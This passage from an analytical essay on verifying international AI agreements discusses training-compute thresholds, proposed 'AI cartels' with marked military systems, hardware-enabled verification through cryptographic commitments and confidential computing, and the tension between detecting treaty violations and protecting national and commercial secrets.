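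National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not alter undetected. A joint secretariat would compare reports on chip use with chip inventories and other evidence, and could request access if the reports did not match. Daley does not claim that the two governments would agree to these arrangements. He assumes that both expect AI development to continue, and that neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. A state that expected such a monopoly would prefer to surprise its rival.

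Daley places compute within the framework by comparing it with missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, fixed and recognisable by satellite. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often inside a plant with commercial secrets. A cluster of thousands of chips resembles a silo in its size and its need for power, cooling and networking, but resembles a fermenter in its use, because the same cluster may serve scientists, customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

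Under Daley's agreement, the monitor would rely mainly on the features that resemble those of a silo, though the disclosure constraint would remain. Timing would also matter because, as Daley points out, the other side gets no warning if the monitor discovers a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

### What a threshold misses

A rule that covers every large run also burdens civilian AI. Hickey calls compute controls a coarse tool because they tend to restrict civilian and military capacity together. Having to declare runs would burden companies less than a cap, but they would still have to admit monitors and reveal their plans to a rival government. Companies might push to exempt commercial models, and armed forces might want an exemption for national security. Either exemption would bring back the original dilemma, because the monitor would again have to determine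 what a run was for.

A state could also declare a commercial model honestly and later fine-tune it for military use. The other side would know from the declaration that a powerful model existed, but not how its owner would use it after training.

The threshold also works only while training compute is a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Daley distinguishes several ways the proxy could fail. A hidden cluster is a detection problem, while a run spread across companies or countries is an accounting problem, because someone must decide which pieces belong together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that machines need to exchange updates less often during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. This makes training easier to distribute.

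Better algorithms could also let a run fall below the threshold without any concealment. If developers needed only a tenth as many operations for the same capability, a run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to 10²⁵. Negotiators could lower the threshold to match, but 10,000 chips at the assumed speed would then reach it in 29 days instead of 290, and more civilian projects would fall under the agreement.

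Reasoning at run time weakens the proxy further. A finished model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that this could make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as those above it. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴. A thousand chips could complete that training in a month, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor.

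Ord noted in 2025 that many techniques stopped improving results after a point, no matter how much compute the user added. He suggested a second, lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them to benefit from long reasoning. But to apply it, a monitor would need to know how the developer trained the model as well as how much compute the training took.

Governments could also monitor inference. Ansari assessed 20 ways of doing this and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but judged none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Ansari was the only rater, though a second person checked seven of the methods. In an earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

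These weaknesses are a bigger problem for a cap on capability than for a duty to declare large training runs. A cap fails when a permitted run produces the capability the parties wanted to prevent. A declaration agreement would still give notice of the largest runs, which is why Daley defends training compute as a near-term warning indicator. But the warning would lose value if smaller runs produced equally powerful models, and he expects the parties would have to keep revising what they monitor.

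### AI cartels

In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe instead keep the distinction between military and civilian AI and ask governments to make it visible. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards for putting AI into weapons. Military systems might carry a watermark, a cryptographic identifier that inspectors could check. They might also run on special chips or isolated networks, or follow safety protocols that let people trace their decisions. Civilian systems would not need these features.

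Vaynman and Volpe think a cartel is more realistic than an arrangement run by one or two great powers, because many states and companies already have advanced AI. Its members would audit military systems and could refuse military AI technology or security guarantees to countries that did not adopt its standards. Vaynman and Volpe leave the detailed rules to later research.

They think states would join because recognisable weapons are useful. A government can deter rivals with forces they can see, and can still negotiate limits later if a weapon becomes too dangerous or expensive. Companies would join for commercial reasons. Timber certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells at higher prices, and governments could likewise pay more for AI that met the standards. Companies would also fear exclusion from markets. Governments could reduce the cost of compliance, as they do when their customs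 services enforce the Kimberley Process.

Unlike a timber seller, who wants to display a certificate because it raises the price of the wood, the owner of a military system may prefer to conceal what a military mark would reveal. Companies might gladly supply marked systems to a government that demanded them, but the same government could ask for unmarked ones.

Suppose a member state marks some of its military systems and leaves others unmarked. Audits of the marked systems would find nothing wrong. Since civilian AI needs no mark, the unmarked military systems would look civilian. Inspectors could expose them only by working out what unmarked systems were for, which is the problem the marks were meant to solve. A compulsory civilian mark would not solve it either, because a state could put one on a military model. Hickey considered having models identify themselves and warned that their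 owners could manipulate a digital identity.

Separate hardware would be harder to fake than a watermark, but a state could still run a military model on ordinary chips. Vaynman and Volpe cite as a precedent how missiles and space rockets became more distinct during the Cold War. But the superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them, which was useful whether or not anyone could tell them from space rockets. Special chips for military AI would need a similar advantage, such as better security, for states to keep using them when nobody was checking.

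Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the incentive to cheat in a footnote. They expect a cartel to work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long and cheating brought little advantage. Under those conditions a state would have less reason to leave systems unmarked, but other forms of arms control would also be easier. Marks could still help a state that wanted rivals to recognise a particular weapon, and they could prevent some honest mistakes. In the same footnote, Vaynman and Volpe add that the rules must not reveal private corporate information that would weaken the members or create new vulnerabilities, so the proposal still faces the disclosure constraint.

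## Integration: whether monitoring can avoid exposing secrets

If large training runs must be declared, monitors don't have to decide whether a model is military, but they still have to enter data centres that may do military work. Suppose one centre rents its chips to companies, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. To confirm that nobody has used it for an undeclared run, a monitor might ask for the kinds of records that Daley lists, each of which could reveal more than whether the rule was followed.

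| Record | Use in checking compliance | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | The most computation the site could perform | How much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis, and where to attack it |
| Utilisation | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Bottlenecks, outages and surges in secret work |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips worked on one large run | How the site is organised and which parts serve national security |
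| Workload records | What the chips computed | A laboratory's training methods and the armed forces' uses of AI |

More detailed monitoring records are more likely to expose secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that someone who samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip encrypts its work. Aggregated readings do not carry the same risk.

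Exempting secret users from monitoring would protect their secrets but could let a large run go undetected. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 36.5 million chip-days a year, so exempting 8% of its capacity for a year would leave room for a hidden run of that size. In a country with a million such chips, exempting 0.8% would be enough. The monitor therefore has to account for nearly all the chips, including those doing the work a government most wants to hide.

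### Revealing only compliance

Vaynman and Volpe infer the danger of inspections from how widely a country uses a technology, but what inspectors learn also depends on how they inspect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspection that revealed only whether a country was complying would pose no security risk. With such an inspection, integration would still affect how many secrets a data centre holds, but not how many a rival learns.

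Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on the same problem. An instrument that can confirm a warhead is genuine may also collect information about its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes information barriers, which let an instrument take sensitive measurements but keep them from the inspector. The paper proposes a method that would give the inspector only the few counts needed to accept or reject the warhead, not a full spectrum.

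AI monitors would have to check a continuous stream of computation instead of a single object. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements that could detect harmful outcomes in advance. Their objection is stronger against rules on what a model may do than against rules on the size of a training run, which a computer can check by counting operations.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to reveal only compliance. They cite Vaynman and Volpe as an example of earlier work that judged AI verification politically infeasible without examining privacy-preserving technology. Their own analysis builds mainly on Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. The proposal relies on hardware-enabled verification, which checks claims about AI activity with devices built into or attached to chips and data centres. It works as follows:

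1. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware in the inspected state's data centre. Cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering.
2. Both sides secure the site so that no data can enter or leave unnoticed.
3. As the chips work, the verification hardware turns records of their activity into cryptographic commitments and sends these to the rival. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but the owner cannot later substitute different data without producing a different string.
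4. The inspected state sends the full records, encrypted, to a second data centre in a neutral country, which both sides have also inspected. The rival sends its tests there.
5. Computers in the neutral centre recalculate the commitments from the records. If the strings match, the records are genuine, and the computers run the tests on them.
6. Both sides receive the results, and the computers delete the records.

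Under a declaration agreement, for example, a test could add up the operations used to train each model and report only whether any undeclared model's total exceeded the threshold.

The neutral centre would use confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that hides data from whoever operates the machine and lets each side check what code is running. Chips in the first data centre could use the same feature to produce the commitments. Alternatively, network devices could produce them from the traffic between groups of chips.

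The network devices may be easier for rivals to trust because they could use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect or build together. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, so nobody knows how to check one for hidden functions without destroying it.

Armed forces may refuse even to say where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggest housing their data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a joint facility, and its owner could then move it anywhere while its sensors kept reporting. The researchers call the idea speculative and note that a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake, then work out each container's location from the time at which its sensors registered the event.

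### Where secrets could still escape

The rival would keep the content of its tests secret so that developers could not train a model merely to pass them. The inspected state would then have to worry that the rival was using a test to look for something unrelated to the agreement. Even yes-or-no answers could reveal a lot, since 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. Harack and colleagues would let both sides review the testing code and use public tests to check what the secret ones measure, but they concede that such checks may never be perfect.

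If the automated tests gave an unclear answer, human assessors could examine the records inside the neutral centre and report only a verdict. A computer's memory can be wiped, but assessors would remember what they saw, so those who had seen the most sensitive material might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases.

The neutral centre would also be an attractive target, because it would hold both sides' secrets. In 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of no public solution to some of the security problems in building one. Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The proposal alone also cannot verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, as AI agents now routinely do.

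Confidential computing also does not cover data centres that a state has not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that searches for hidden chips lose effectiveness faster than checks on known ones as the activity to be detected gets smaller. If a state actively conceals its sites, monitors cannot rule out a hidden data centre with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Searching for one might take inspectors into military bases and other places unrelated to AI, where confidential computing would not stop them from seeing secrets.

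### How verifiable different agreements would be

Harack and colleagues rate several types of agreement under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for sensitive work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

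| Example of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
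| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The assumption about military use corresponds to part of what Vaynman and Volpe call high integration, so the "yes" for data centres contradicts their forecast. That "yes" is also a forecast, since Harack and colleagues based their ratings on existing research and discussions between specialists, not on trials of a complete system. They estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense effort. They expect the methods available soonest to suit civilian AI better than military AI.

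On weapons, their conclusion is close to Vaynman and Volpe's. Inspectors could examine a weapon to confirm that its AI cannot fire it, or that its processor is too weak for full autonomy, but almost any detail of the design could help an enemy develop countermeasures. Inspectors could instead check that the weapon contains an approved model, but they would then face the problem of software changes that Hickey raised.

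States could also store records of how they used their weapons and submit those records for confidential analysis, perhaps years after a war. Programmers would have to translate legal rules into tests that a computer can run, which Harack and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult.

### Inspectors as a substitute for technology

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to reduce dependence on any single device. The three hardware layers use security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance if states implemented it fully.

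Accuracy and secrecy can conflict in the sensor layer. Trusted computers would re-run samples of declared work to check the records, and power readings would help show whether that work accounted for all the chips' activity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone put only a loose limit on undeclared computing, which further checks such as re-running the declared work can tighten. But to re-run the work, the trusted computers need the code and data that the inspected state wants to protect.

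Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to reveal it or unable to hide it. They also risk exposing unrelated secrets, since an engineer who can reveal a hidden training run may know many of them.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering. Monitors could also receive temporary access to code, which would help them use power consumption and similar measurements to recognise different kinds of work.

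Under Vaynman and Volpe's framework, access that helps detect violations can also expose secrets, and the risk depends on the type of access. Counting chips may be fairly safe. Harack and colleagues think an inspector using only human senses would see little beyond the building's layout, its equipment and the connections between machines. The visit would still reveal the site's exact location, while a chip that reports its own location might reveal only the general area. Access to code is much more dangerous because it could expose commercial methods and military applications.

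Limiting the connections between chips would avoid that exposure. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. They can send text answers to users but cannot efficiently exchange the updates needed for a larger training run. Inspectors could check the connection limit without seeing any code. But the owner could no longer combine the chips for other large jobs. The limit would also become less effective if developers found ways to train with fewer exchanges.

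Some forms of physical inspection are also closer to ready than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but cites an auditing framework whose highest level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. A treaty between rivals would probably need some of those measures, because a state determined to cheat would prepare for ordinary visits.

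By 2026, chips with confidential computing were on sale, and Gargiulo and Kulp had tested workload detection on a single chip. For the network layer, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a schematic design for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The design does not address undeclared chips. This progress makes a complete system more plausible, but does not show that one would withstand a government with its own engineers and intelligence services.

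### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley doubts that better technology will remove the disclosure problem, because tools that detect violations can also extract secrets from compliance data. A series of narrow reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and supply-chain data, the reports might reveal when a laboratory plans to develop its next model. A government must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data a rival has stored.

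Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The predicted loop is plausible, but it may be weaker than Daley suggests. As Harack and colleagues point out, monitoring does no additional harm if it reveals only what a rival's intelligence agencies already know. Better analysis would help those agencies even without an agreement, so inspections might add less to what they know. The strength of the loop depends on how much more a rival could learn by combining compliance data with its other intelligence.

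To slow the loop, Daley proposes that monitoring have "filterability", meaning that it separates evidence of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Designers would have to test what leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. The idea extends Vaynman's concern with demonstrable control over the information monitors collect.

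The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its technical body would pass all the information it received to the United States and China unfiltered, so that each could judge compliance independently. This removes the need to trust the technical body's judgement, but it lets each government analyse the other's monitoring data for any purpose. Filtering the data would reveal less to each government but require it to place more trust in the filter.

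The evidence that filterability can work is limited. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He says this work does not establish that a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile state, and he calls that possibility a conjecture. Filters also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn outside the agreement.

### How much certainty is enough

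Even a well-tested system would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political rather than scientific judgement about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

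Later arguments about test bans followed a similar pattern. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a state would face if caught. Muffling was possible, but the science did not determine how much that should count against a treaty.

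Negotiators on AI would have to decide the smallest undeclared run that monitors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and with what probability. In a country with a million chips, at the speed assumed above, monitors would have to account for more than 99.2% of a year's chip time to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations. To rule out a run of 10²⁵, they would have to account for more than 99.9%. Someone who wanted to block an agreement could demand the stricter standard, knowing that it would require more intrusive monitoring.

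Daley suggests that governments, companies and independent scientists begin testing monitoring systems together before negotiating positions harden. They would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later included in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles.
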